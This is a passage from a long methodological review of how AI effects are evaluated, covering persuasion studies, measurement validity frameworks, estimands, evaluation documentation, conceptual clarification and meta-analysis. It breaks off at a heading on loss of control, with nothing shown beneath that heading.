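Results also depend on when persuasion is measured. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to an older model remained after a month. If the 21-point effect faded at that rate, 8 or 9 points would remain after a month. Measuring persuasion straight after one conversation therefore overstates its effect on election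 day, unless campaigns can repeat the conversation.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. This is convincing for a general-purpose chatbot that people open to get help with something else, but less so for campaigns and fundraisers, who already start conversations by text message. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that their conditions, with a median conversation of 14 minutes, would be hard to reproduce with people who aren't paid to stay.

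Observers outside the experiments have also asked why AI persuasion isn't more visible. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that persuasion in studies has not translated into the real world, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, expects real influence to be harder to achieve than the experiments might suggest. The lack of visible cases is some evidence against very large effects but little evidence against small ones. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it would usually miss a one-point shift, which could still decide a close referendum.

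### Sources of disagreement in the four cases

The table gives a judgement of how much each source of disagreement contributes, because nobody has measured this. Several things differ between the trials at once, especially in tutoring.

| Case | Definitions | Comparisons | Settings | Real contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice: models name 95% of conditions, but their users name under 35% | Main source: a model's score or what people achieve with it | Minor: only the trials have a control group | May explain why medical students benefited and the public did not | None found |
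| Software work: high benchmark scores, but tasks took 19% longer | Large: code that passes tests or finished work | Large: no human alternative or an expert without AI | Large: experts, familiar code and early-2025 tools | Yes: developers thought they had saved time when they had lost it |
| Tutoring: effects of +0.26, about +0.07 and −0.37 | Some: test scores or grades | Large: teacher-led use or mere access, and ordinary lessons or other software | Some: pupils' starting level and the quality of ordinary teaching | Possible: 15% use is too low to explain the drop in Maryland |
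| Persuasion: 1 point or 21 | Minor: three meanings of "points" | Main source: covert or open argument | Minor: both effects appeared in one trial | None found |

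## How can the disputed concepts be clarified?

Some of these conflicts would have been obvious from the start if the researchers had stated what they meant by success and what they were comparing it with. Other fields had this problem long before AI, and several of their methods can be used in AI evaluation.

### From "demeaning" to a number

In *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt a framework that the political scientists Adcock and Collier published in 2001. Social scientists have been measuring contested ideas such as democracy and ideology for more than fifty years. The framework separates four levels that AI researchers often conflate. The paper's running example is how much demeaning text a chatbot produces.

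| Level | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by the word | Any text that demeans any social group, in any sense |
| Systematized concept | One explicit definition that says what to measure | Certain patterns of language about certain groups |
| Measurement instruments | The procedures for measuring it | Annotators, written guidelines and a rule for adding up |
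| Measurements | The results | A number for each reply |

Getting from the first level to the second takes several choices. The researchers might pick three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and a definition, such as text with dehumanizing or offensive associations. Because that definition is still too vague to use for counting, they would then draw on sociolinguistics, social psychology and anthropology to identify patterns in such text. They might settle on these: equating a group with an animal, recommending that people treat it like one, equating it with an object or describing it as if it were one, and equating it with a disease. The number of times each pattern occurs in a reply is an *indicator*, and the sum of the indicators is the amount of demeaning text. A reply that calls older workers rusty machines and says women should be kept like pets would score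 2.

Operationalization, the step to the third level, starts with deciding who will annotate the replies. Sociolinguists are good at spotting the patterns, members of the three groups know what it is like to be targeted by them, and crowdworkers are cheap but may need more training. The annotators need guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a pilot study is needed to find out where they disagree.

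The researchers also need a set of replies to measure, and they have to decide what those replies should represent. Replies from ordinary use show what a typical user will encounter, while replies to people trying to provoke the chatbot are more useful for building defences. If the chatbot is not yet public, there is no ordinary use to sample. Replaying messages that people sent to another chatbot doesn't solve this, because what people type depends on what the chatbot has just told them. Researchers can use simulated users instead, but somebody then has to check that they behave like real ones.

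The framework also includes a process for checking the results, which Wallach and colleagues call interrogation. It draws on seven kinds of evidence.

| Kind of validity | Question | A problem it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look reasonable? | A colleague notices that the patterns leave out common slurs |
| Content | Does the definition cover the concept, and do the instruments match the definition? | A bug leaves one pattern out of the total |
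| Convergent | Do the scores agree with other validated measures of the same or a similar concept? | A classifier trained to find the same patterns gives very different counts |
| Discriminant | Do they differ from measures of other concepts? | The scores merely track hostile language |
| Hypothesis | Do they confirm what people already know about the concept? | Users often complain about demeaning text, but not about the replies with high scores |
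| Predictive | Do they predict related things? | The scores are no higher when users have mentioned one of the groups |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the measure? | A filter based on it blocks a disabled user who wants help writing about her own life |

People who aren't engineers can contribute to most of this, but they matter most at the second level. Someone with a disability could read one page of definitions and object that it omits a pattern she meets all the time, being called "inspirational" for doing ordinary things. If the definition existed only inside a classifier, she would have to infer it from thousands of outputs. Two widely used stereotyping benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, gave crowdworkers little more than a general definition, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype.

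The framework exposes disagreements but has no rule for settling them. For example, other disabled people may like being called inspirational. Adding up the patterns is also debatable, because a reply that calls a group a disease scores 1 while a reply with three clumsy comparisons scores 3. Linguistics cannot establish how many clumsy comparisons are as bad as one call for eradication. But with an explicit definition, critics can at least see the rule and recalculate the scores with a different one.

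### Objections from engineers

Wallach and colleagues answer six objections they have heard in conversation. Some engineers say they already think about their assumptions. If so, writing them down should be little extra work and may turn up a few they had missed. Others say they already check their measures against labelled data. Wallach and colleagues reply that this is only one narrow kind of check, and that the labels themselves may not have been validated. Others object that evaluating AI isn't social science. Wallach and colleagues respond that people use chatbots for subjective, human tasks, so measuring what chatbots do is a new type of social science.

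One practical objection is that engineers may have no time, money or desire to talk to social scientists. Wallach and colleagues reply that anyone can use the framework alone, though consulting others is wise when the stakes are high. Another objection is that getting the field to adopt the framework would be a lot of work. Wallach and colleagues agree, but add that computer science has gained from similar separations before. For example, in the 1960s the designers of IBM's System/360 separated a computer's logical structure from its physical construction.

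The remaining objection, that current evaluations are flawed but "kind of work", is harder to dismiss. Jo and Wilson discuss a version of it, in which benchmarks are engineering tools for quick comparisons and need no theory. An engineer can check whether last night's update broke something without defining reasoning. The definition becomes necessary when a launch announcement cites the same score as proof that the model reasons. Jo and Wilson accept quick benchmarks but want the assumptions stated, since other people will reuse the results.

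Wallach and colleagues do not show that evaluations built on their framework lead to better decisions, and they warn against assuming this happens automatically. Social scientists have often found that understanding a problem better doesn't produce better policy.

### An estimand for a writing aid

A systematized concept specifies what researchers measure. A study of AI's effects also has to specify a comparison, which is part of its estimand. Estimands are common in clinical trials. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, compare three ways of writing one:

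- *PICO* stands for population, intervention, comparator and outcome. It is short enough for searching databases but leaves too much open to define an effect.
- The *target trial* framework asks researchers to write the protocol of the randomized trial that would answer their question, even if they will only analyse existing records.
- *E9(R1)*, a 2019 guideline that European, American and Chinese drug regulators have adopted, concentrates on *intercurrent events*. These are events after the start of treatment that affect how to interpret the outcome or whether it exists at all, such as patients giving up the drug or dying.

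The table uses the target trial framework for an invented study of whether an AI writing aid makes students better writers.

| Component | Choice |
|---|---|
| Population | First-year students at one university who have never used the aid |
| First strategy | Get feedback from version 3 of the aid on every draft for 12 weeks, but stop if it invents a source |
| Second strategy | Write the same drafts with only a spellchecker |
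| Assignment | By chance, and students know which strategy they have |
| Follow-up | From the first draft to a supervised essay in week 13 |
| Outcome | Mark out of 100 for the supervised essay, written without AI, with 0 for anyone who has left the course |
| Contrast | Difference in average marks if every student followed the assigned strategy |

Each line rules out a different study that could have had the same title. If students wrote the final essay with the aid, the study would measure what they can produce with help, which might improve while their unaided writing got worse. Under the clause about invented sources, a student who stops using the aid because it made up a reference has followed the strategy, but one who stops out of boredom has not. Hernán and colleagues make the same distinction between a patient who stops taking a drug because of serious side effects and one who stops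 because he dislikes his doctor.

Students who leave the course have no final essay. Giving them 0 treats leaving as the worst possible result, so a few extra departures could outweigh a real improvement among the rest. Researchers could instead estimate the effect on students who would have stayed under either strategy, but nobody can identify those students. Hernán and colleagues consider such estimands not directly relevant to decision-makers.

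The last line of the table is important. In a group of 100 students, 50 are strong writers who would score 70 without the aid, and 50 are weaker writers who would score 50. The aid adds 5 points to the mark of anyone who uses it. When the university offers it to all 100, 40 of the strong writers and 20 of the weaker ones use it. A control group with the same mix averages 60.

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
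|---|---|---|
| Everyone offered the aid with the control group | 60 + 0.6 × 5 − 60 | 3 points |
| Everyone using the aid with nobody using it | 65 − 60 | 5 points |
| Those who used the aid with the control group | (40 × 75 + 20 × 55) ÷ 60 − 60 | 8.3 points |

As with the AI tutors, an institution needs the first figure and a committed user needs the second. The 8.3 mixes the aid's benefit with strong writers' greater willingness to use it, so it is not the effect of anything. Researchers often report such a figure as the "per-protocol" effect, but Hernán and colleagues explain that the term properly refers to what would happen if everybody followed the protocol. To estimate that, researchers would have to measure and adjust for whatever influences both use and marks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for reporting the effect of being assigned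 the AI separately from the effect among people who used it. In this example the effect among users is also 5 points, but only because the aid helps everyone equally.

AI makes one component, the treatment, especially hard to write. In a drug trial, the treatment is the same pill for everyone. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that a person and an AI system produce a conversation jointly, over time, which complicates the link between what researchers assign and what people experience. One student may ask the writing aid to check commas, and another may ask it for a whole essay. Both have used the aid, but they have had different treatments, which no researcher assigned. The first strategy in the table limits this variation by specifying feedback on drafts, though students may not keep to it.

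Estimands also go by different names. The "treatment policy" strategy in E9(R1) corresponds to the "effect of assignment" in the target trial framework and the "intention-to-treat effect" in many trial reports. This is a small case of the jangle fallacy, in which different names make the same thing look like different things. Hernán and colleagues recommend the target trial framework, which Hernán helped to develop, and translate between the three sets of terms.

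### Cards and factsheets

Definitions and estimands help readers only if researchers publish them. Jo and Wilson propose a one-page Evaluation Card for this, and *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) proposes a longer questionnaire. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automates most of the documentation. This tool is different from Jo and Wilson's card despite having almost the same name, so a reader who sees that an evaluation "has an evaluation card" will have to ask which one.

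| | Evaluation Card (Jo and Wilson) | Eval Factsheets | Evaluation Cards (Reuel and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Four items: what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, what the evaluators varied or held fixed, and whether the conclusions survive a different theory of capability | 27 questions on who made the evaluation, what it measures, its data, its procedure and its reliability | Details of benchmarks, test runs and models |
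| Who fills it in | The evaluator | The evaluator | Mostly software, from published sources |
| Main strength | Asks directly about meaning | Covers many kinds of evaluation | Already covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks |
| Evidence so far | A demonstration that the choice of theory affects the conclusions | Completed examples for three well-known benchmarks | An audit of current reporting |

The questionnaire from Bordes and colleagues at Meta includes a question about what an evaluation is for. An evaluation that helps engineers improve a model should be fast and detailed, while one that helps a regulator should focus on rare but serious failures. Readers who know an evaluation's purpose can tell when someone is using the result for a different purpose.

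The software from Reuel and colleagues traces each score to its origin. For example, one claim is that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The full record shows that Artificial Analysis reported this figure, and that it measures accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, a smaller version of the benchmark. Two companies that both quote a "MATH" score may therefore have used different questions.

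In the audit of about 102,000 published results, the record for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that the tool checks for. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, all the results came from a single party. When several organizations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold about half the time. These figures may be too pessimistic, because a detail can appear in a technical report but not in the databases that the tool reads.

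None of this shows that documentation changes what evaluators do. Bordes and colleagues give examples showing that someone can complete their questionnaire, but they say only that they hope others will adopt it. The audit took place about half a year after they published the questionnaire, which is too soon to judge its influence. Model cards, which describe a model and its intended uses, date from 2019, and the gaps the audit found suggest that they have not led to thorough reporting of evaluations. Reuel and colleagues automated their form because, they say, forms filled in by hand have historically not been widely adopted.

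Automation removes the paperwork, but software can copy a definition only if somebody has published one. A person therefore still has to answer Jo and Wilson's first question, about what a higher score means, and a hurried evaluator can answer with something as vague as "better reasoning". A conference could test whether cards help by requiring them for a random half of the papers that introduce benchmarks. Readers who hadn't seen the results would then try to identify what each benchmark measures and which others it can be compared with. If the cards made no difference to their answers, the conference could drop the requirement.

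### Fish and piscis

The discussion so far has assumed that researchers can find a good definition once they try. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a method for making one, called *explication*, which replaces a vague concept with a more exact one for a particular purpose. In his best-known example, the everyday word "fish" once covered whales and dolphins. Their anatomy and ancestry differ so much from those of other sea animals that biologists could say little about the whole class. In Carnap's account, they replaced it with a narrower concept, *piscis*, which excludes whales and dolphins.

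According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, he wanted the new concept to be exact, similar to the old one, fruitful, and as simple as the other three aims allow. Each aim is a matter of degree, and a less similar concept is acceptable if it brings other benefits, as it did with the whales. The first step is to specify which use of the word needs clarifying. The logician Alfred Tarski, for example, explicated "true" as it applies to sentences, not as it is used in "true friend".

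Carnap's own work on the word "confirm" is useful to anyone who reads research on AI. He found that scientists use it in two senses. If H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence, then

- E *absolutely* confirms H if P(H | E) > t, where t is some high threshold
- E *incrementally* confirms H if P(H | E) > P(H).

Evidence confirms a hypothesis incrementally if it raises the hypothesis's probability, and absolutely if the resulting probability is above a chosen threshold. If a survey raises a reviewer's probability that companion chatbots make teenagers lonelier from 20% to 35%, and the threshold is 90%, the survey confirms the hypothesis only incrementally. One newspaper could then correctly report that the survey confirms the danger, and another that the danger remains unconfirmed. Conversely, evidence that lowers a probability from 98% to 95% counts against the hypothesis but leaves it confirmed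 in the absolute sense. Mixing the two senses led the philosopher Carl Hempel from plausible assumptions to the absurd result that every statement confirms every other.

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject, because someone puzzled about an ordinary concept gets an answer about a different one. Carnap replied that the puzzle often comes from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappears when the vagueness is removed. This is convincing for "confirm", where both senses are kept and each has a clear definition. It is less convincing when a company explicates "safe" as "refuses 99% of forbidden requests", because that definition doesn't answer a patient who asks whether a chatbot is safe to consult about chest pain.

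### The jobs that concepts do

Philosophers now call the wider practice of assessing and improving concepts *conceptual engineering*. The improvements need not be mathematical. Sally Haslanger, for example, proposed definitions of race and gender designed to help people resist oppression. Whatever their aim, anyone improving a concept has to ask what it is for. In *Fixing Foundational Concepts in Machine Learning*, forthcoming in the journal *Synthese*, Grote and Huang identify five functions of concepts in machine learning.

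| Job | A concept that does it | A concept that fails at it |
|---|---|---|
| Unify research | "Loss function", the quantity that training tries to reduce, applies to very different kinds of model | "Robustness" has a separate technical definition in each subfield, with no clear common core |
| Explain | "Performative prediction" explains how a forecast can come true by changing people's behaviour | "Regularization" meant techniques that stop models from memorizing their data, until some networks did well without them |
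| Inspire new designs | "Attention", borrowed from psychology, led to the design behind today's language models | Borrowed terms such as "theory of mind" cause trouble once people use them to judge what models can do |
| Guide choices | "Epistemic risk" reminds developers to weigh the harm from each type of error | "Interpretability" has so many meanings that it rules out no particular model |
| Support regulation | "Differential privacy" gives officials and engineers a common measure | Statistical measures of "discrimination" leave out the context that the law considers |

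A concept can be useful for one purpose but not for another. Engineers could build on the idea of "attention" even though attention in a neural network has little in common with attention in a brain. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the name that a model notices things as people do. The concept of "fairness" unites a research community with its own conferences, whose members study everything from biased data to theories of justice. If they all defined fairness by a single statistical formula, they could compare their results more easily, but much of their work would no longer count as fairness research.

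The purpose of the definition also matters. In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) recommend first choosing a specific *conception* of the general concept that suits the context, and then choosing a metric for that conception. They use the example of a bank that lends with the help of AI. In an invented version of this example, two groups have 100 applicants each. In group A, 80 would repay a loan, and in group B, 40 would. The bank can tell exactly which applicants would repay and lends to them first.

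| Loans to A and B | Same approval rate? | Same share of non-payers approved? | Same share of payers approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 40 | No: 80% and 40% | Yes: none | Yes: all |
| 60 and 60 | Yes: 60% | No: 0% and 33% | No: 75% and 100% |
| 40 and 40 | Yes: 40% | Yes: none | No: 50% and 100% |

Each column is a respectable measure of fairness, and no policy in the table satisfies all three. The reason is arithmetical. If a share r of a group would repay, and the bank approves a share p of the payers and a share n of the non-payers, then

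approval rate = p × r + n × (1 − r).

When p and n are the same for the two groups but r differs, their approval rates can match only if p equals n, which means the bank ignores whether people will repay. Publishing all three measures therefore doesn't remove the need to decide which matters most.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's first step is to ask what fairness is supposed to achieve here. If the aim is to avoid leaving a disadvantaged group worse off, equal approval rates may be a poor choice. They cite simulations in which equal approval rates led to so many defaults in the disadvantaged group that the harm could exceed the benefit of wider access to loans. The 20 extra loans to group B in the table would have the same effect. If the aim is to make up for past exclusion, someone might still defend those loans. A bank that takes both steps still has to answer the moral question, but it can't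 treat that question as a technical one.

### Why some definitions catch on

A good definition only helps if people use it. Everyday language is hard to change on purpose, but Grote and Huang think the terms used in machine learning are easier to change, since a few influential papers or a revised textbook may be enough. They say the new concept must be similar enough to the old one for people to recognize it, and researchers must have a way to measure it.

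François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence because developers can raise skill by adding training data. He also created a benchmark of puzzles that were easy for people and hard for machines. The benchmark became a competition with a million-dollar prize, and the definition spread along with it.

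Differential privacy is an even clearer success. It requires that the results of an analysis hardly depend on whether any one person's data are included. If M is the procedure, D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one person, and S is any set of possible results, then

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

where smaller values of ε and δ give more protection. With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, adding one person's records can make any result at most about 11% more likely. Companies and governments have adopted the definition, partly because it gives a lawyer and an engineer two numbers to negotiate over. It does not cover everything people mean by privacy. Someone who never wanted the company to collect her data will not feel better because ε is small.

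Intersectional fairness has been harder to clarify. Its supporters want AI systems to be fair to people who belong to several groups at once, such as black women, whose disadvantages can be greater than the sum of those from being black and being a woman. But the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of characteristics considered. Ten characteristics with two values each produce 1,024 groups, so a dataset of 10,000 people has fewer than ten in the average group, too few for a meaningful test. Some researchers relax the statistical requirements for small groups, which lowers the standard for people who are often already marginalized. Others guarantee every group a minimum standard of treatment, but large disparities can remain above that minimum.

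The example shows that requiring concepts to be measurable can lead researchers to choose, among competing definitions, the one with a convenient dataset, even if it leaves out what people cared about. Grote and Huang accept that a concept nobody can measure yet may still be valuable, since it reveals what the available methods miss. Defining robustness by target, modifier, domain and tolerance avoids this problem better than most definitions do. This definition stays close to existing uses and sets out what evaluators need to specify, while leaving them to decide which changes matter.

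### Agreed vocabularies and structured dialogue

Governments and standards bodies publish lists of agreed terms. ISO and IEC have a standard for AI terminology. In 2023, the American standards agency NIST published a glossary called *The Language of Trustworthy AI*, and the EU and the United States issued a joint list of 65 terms. Definitions can spread from one institution to another. For example, the AI Act's definition of an "AI system" closely follows the OECD's.

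Agreeing on definitions still leaves much to settle about measurement. Most glossary entries describe the background concept in a sentence or two and omit the choices that affect a score. The ISO/IEC definition of robustness, for example, leaves companies to choose which circumstances to test. NIST's glossary lists more than one definition for many terms, which fairly reflects how people use them but leaves readers to choose among them. A vocabulary is most useful for catching misunderstandings between people already trying to cooperate, such as American and European officials drafting guidance on the same risk.

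People can also clarify their terms by talking. The Toolbox Dialogue Initiative, based at Michigan State University, runs workshops for research teams from several disciplines. Participants rate how far they agree with statements about research, discuss them, and then usually rate them again. A workshop for AI evaluators might use the statement "A model that gives harmful instructions has caused harm, even if nobody follows them." A security researcher and a psychologist who had worked together for a year might find that one strongly agrees and the other strongly disagrees.

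The evidence for these workshops comes largely from participants' own reports and changes in their ratings, neither of which shows that a team goes on to do better research. Changes in ratings are particularly hard to interpret. If the security researcher and the psychologist give closer answers afterwards, they may have understood each other, or one may have deferred to the other. If their answers move apart, the workshop may have succeeded by revealing a disagreement they had missed because they were using the same word.

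A more convincing test would measure the effect of structured dialogue on a team's work. Researchers could randomly assign 40 teams to hold either a structured dialogue or an ordinary meeting of the same length, then ask every member to independently sort the same 100 chatbot replies into harmful and harmless. If members of the dialogue teams agreed with one another more often, or predicted more accurately where they would disagree, the method would have changed something that affects results.

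### One definition or several?

Many people who complain about confused terminology want the field to agree on one definition of each term. Shared definitions would make results easier to compare and combine, and would help readers outside the field, who can't be expected to know that two "hallucination rates" measure different things.

A disputed concept may need different definitions for different purposes. Piscis, which excludes whales and dolphins, is the better concept for a biologist, but an official who wants to protect sea animals from ship noise needs a class that includes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Carnap's method allows several explications of the same concept for different purposes, and that none of them is the correct one. In AI, a definition precise enough for a benchmark may be useless in law. EU anti-discrimination law is deliberately general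 so that member states can adapt it to their own circumstances, whereas a developer training a model to avoid discrimination needs a formula. Imposing that formula on the courts would stop them from considering the circumstances of each case.

Definitions also serve interests, so it matters who would write a single definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Its test case is the claim that current systems already count as AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

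| What the definition measures | Is the claim true by this definition? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Position on a scale of depth and breadth of ability | No |
| A profile of human-like cognitive abilities | No |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | No |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Nothing, because the term is not fit for a yes-or-no verdict | No answer |

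The verdicts rest on sources from 2024 and 2025, and newer systems might well get different verdicts. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, and says that others would need to repeat the work to validate it. The table still shows how the same facts can support several announcements. An announcement that AGI has arrived could move share prices, trigger regulation or affect contractual rights, and each company building the systems circulates a definition that suits its own plans. Aguilera Briones therefore proposes asking who wrote any given definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may change it.

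Allowing several definitions doesn't remove this problem and can make it worse. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp compare the selective use of AI metrics with greenwashing, in which companies publicize only favorable environmental figures. Each additional definition gives a company another chance to get a favorable result. If a chatbot has a 20% probability of passing each of five independent safety tests, the probability that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. Clear labels would not help much if the company published only the passing results. The company would have to name its test before seeing the results, or publish all five results.

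For most research, several labelled definitions are better than one, because a single definition would be either too vague to measure or too narrow for half of the people who need it. The labels should describe how the concepts differ, because "unsupported by the source" and "factually wrong" are harder to confuse than two kinds of hallucination. When one decision must apply to everyone, such as a regulator's threshold, a single definition is worth its drawbacks, provided that someone other than the companies it covers has the power to revise it.

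Results are harder to compare when researchers use different definitions, but applying two definitions to the same material can make some comparisons possible again. If annotators checked 1,000 summaries of patients' notes, they might find 120 with claims that the notes don't support, 80 with factual errors, and 50 with both. This would show that the two measures overlap but that neither can replace the other. The overlap might differ for another model or kind of document, so researchers would have to repeat the check from time to time.

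## How can different kinds of evidence be combined?

Clear definitions show which results concern the same thing, but somebody still has to work out what conclusion those results support together. Medicine has long experience of this, and its standard method is *meta-analysis*, which calculates a weighted average of several studies' results.

### What an average assumes

In the simplest kind of meta-analysis, precise studies count for more:

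pooled effect = Σ wᵢxᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 ÷ SEᵢ²

Here xᵢ is the effect that study i found, and SEᵢ is its standard error. The method assumes that all the studies estimate the same quantity and that their results differ only by chance. Four trials that each find a gain of 3 points with a standard error of 2 are inconclusive on their own. If the assumptions hold, pooling them gives a gain of 3 points with a standard error of 1, which chance alone is unlikely to produce.

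Suppose one trial finds that a medical chatbot raises nurses' share of correct triage decisions by 12 percentage points, and another finds that it lowers patients' share by 4. Both estimates have a standard error of 2 points. Pooling them gives a gain of 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 7. Neither group gains 4 points, though a health ministry might take the result as good evidence of a modest benefit. The figure would be right only for a service with equal numbers of nurses and patients. A second trial with nurses could raise the average to almost 7 without any change in the chatbot or its users.

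A *random-effects* meta-analysis allows true effects to vary between studies and estimates their average. In this example, its interval runs from about −12 to +20, which at least shows that the studies' results differ. But nobody has said which population of studies the average describes. The ministry needs to know that nurses gain and patients lose, and averaging removes that information. Similarly, a simple average of the three main results on AI tutors is about −0.01 standard deviations, which describes none of the three programmes.

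The weights also reflect only chance error. Gallup's survey of nearly 16,000 young people would dominate an average with a few small trials of companion chatbots, although its main weakness is confounding, which a larger sample doesn't reduce. Pooling makes sense when the studies estimate similar quantities and the reviewers have already dealt with bias.

### Agreement between flawed methods

*Triangulation* means checking whether methods with different weaknesses support the same conclusion. It doesn't require a common unit, so it can compare a survey with a trial or an interview. *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (Gupta and De, 2026) traces it to social science in 1970 and notes that epidemiologists formalized it in 2016.

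Comparing methods is most useful when their errors bias the results in opposite directions. A survey will exaggerate the effect of companion chatbots on loneliness if lonely people seek them out. A trial will understate the effect if people in the control group use chatbots too. If both found that chatbots increased loneliness, neither error could explain both results.

Agreement between methods is much less informative when they share errors. Suppose a reviewer thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and that each of three methods would support it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. If the methods err independently, support from all three raises the probability to 98%. If they always make the same mistakes, the second and third methods add nothing, and the probability rises only to 80%.

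AI evaluations can easily share errors. Two benchmarks may use the same language model to grade answers, or several of the tested models may derive from the same original. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns that 32 comparisons among related models on shared benchmarks are not 32 independent replications. Gupta and De's method has a similar limitation, because it runs eleven statistical analyses on one dataset and averages their outputs on a scale from 0 to 1. An unrecorded confounder could bias all eleven. They present the score as a way to choose hypotheses to investigate, not as a probability that one thing causes another. Before counting agreement as support, a reviewer should ask whether one mistake could have produced all the results.

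### Correlations and mechanisms

Evidential pluralism is more specific about which evidence to compare. The philosophers Russo and Williamson proposed its core idea in 2007, and Shan and Williamson developed it for social science and policy in 2023. Jones, Trofimov and colleagues, including Williamson, set out and defend the theory in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (2026).

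According to the theory, A causing B is only one possible explanation for a correlation between them. If A does cause B, some mechanism must connect them, and this mechanism, together with anything that counteracts it, must account for the size of the correlation. Establishing that A causes B therefore requires establishing both that they are correlated and that such a mechanism exists.

Reviewers look at association studies, which compare B with and without A, and at mechanistic studies, which test particular steps between A and B. One study can provide evidence of both an association and a mechanism. A very good randomized trial can rule out so many other explanations that it is also evidence that some mechanism exists, even if nobody knows what it is, so the theory doesn't require a full account of how aspirin works.

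Critics object that mechanistic reasoning has a poor record. Doctors knew that irregular heartbeats caused many deaths after heart attacks, and reasoned that drugs to suppress them would save lives. A trial in the 1980s found that more patients died on the drugs than without them. Critics also say that a method requiring more judgements gives biased reviewers and drug companies more opportunities to influence the result.

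Jones and colleagues reply that mechanistic studies include laboratory experiments, simulations, interviews and some randomized trials, and that reviewers can check each kind for bias with a suitable checklist. Mechanistic and association studies also tend to have different biases, so each can expose errors in the other. Reviewers who must consider all the relevant evidence have less room to pick the studies they like. The theory also sets a higher standard than statistical significance, because reviewers must be confident that further research won't overturn the result.

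Jones and colleagues model such a review on the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which classifies substances by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. Separate groups of experts rate the evidence from people, from animals and about mechanisms, and a fixed table converts the three ratings into a classification. Limited evidence from people can be enough for the highest category if the other two kinds are strong. The agency also publishes its experts' conflicts of interest and lets outsiders observe.

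This reply shows that reviewers can control the bias, but not that they usually do. The main example is a review of face-mask mandates during the Covid-19 pandemic by two of the paper's own authors, who concluded that mandates reduce infections. A well-known review of 18 trials had found little or no benefit from masks, but they treated it as inconclusive because of flaws in the trials. They also drew support from a review whose observational studies mostly had a critical risk of bias. Both decisions may be right, but a sceptic could say the reviewers had enough freedom to reach the conclusion they preferred. A better test would be to give the same studies to several independent teams and see whether those that used this method agreed more often than those that looked only at trials.

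### When a mechanism changes the conclusion

Stegenga, in *Evidence of effectiveness* (2022), uses probability theory to work out when mechanistic evidence matters. By Bayes' theorem,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

where H is the causal hypothesis and E is new statistical evidence. What people know about mechanisms affects P(H), the probability before the new evidence arrives. The table gives some invented cases. Its third column shows how many times more likely the trial's result would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false.

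| Case | Probability before | Strength of the trial | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good trial, little known about the mechanism | 50% | 10 | 91% |
| Good trial, but a mechanism seems almost impossible | 1% | 10 | 9% |
| Biased trial, little known about the mechanism | 50% | 2 | 67% |
| Biased trial, well-supported mechanism | 80% | 2 | 89% |

Stegenga illustrates an almost impossible mechanism with a randomized trial in which people prayed for hospital patients years after their stay. The patients who received prayers had done slightly better. Hardly anyone should believe that the prayers helped, because chance or error is a much more plausible explanation than a cause that worked backwards in time.

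Mechanistic knowledge therefore matters most when it makes a hypothesis very likely or very unlikely, or when the statistical evidence is poor. It matters least when a strong trial tests a hypothesis that was neither very likely nor very unlikely to begin with. Stegenga adds that judging whether a hypothesis was plausible beforehand usually involves thinking about mechanisms. His argument is a good reason to consider mechanisms in every case, but it doesn't show that every causal claim needs separate mechanistic studies, since earlier statistical evidence can also make a hypothesis plausible.

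Neither Stegenga nor Jones and colleagues apply these ideas to chatbots, so this example is an extrapolation. Researchers might want to test whether a companion chatbot makes teenagers lonelier by encouraging them to stay at home. Surveys have found a correlation between chatbot use and loneliness, but they can't rule out confounding. The proposed mechanism has three steps: the chatbot gives this advice, teenagers follow it, and seeing less of their friends makes them lonelier. Evaluators could use simulated teenagers to check whether the chatbot gives the advice, and researchers could use diaries to check whether real teenagers follow it. A reviewer could not call this mechanism established until the diary study has been done.

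Dividing the claim into steps is particularly useful because models change often. After an update, evaluators could repeat the test of the chatbot's advice in a day, while a new trial would take months. If the chatbot no longer gave the advice, evaluators would have one less reason to expect harm, though others might remain.

### A review of the evidence on loss of control

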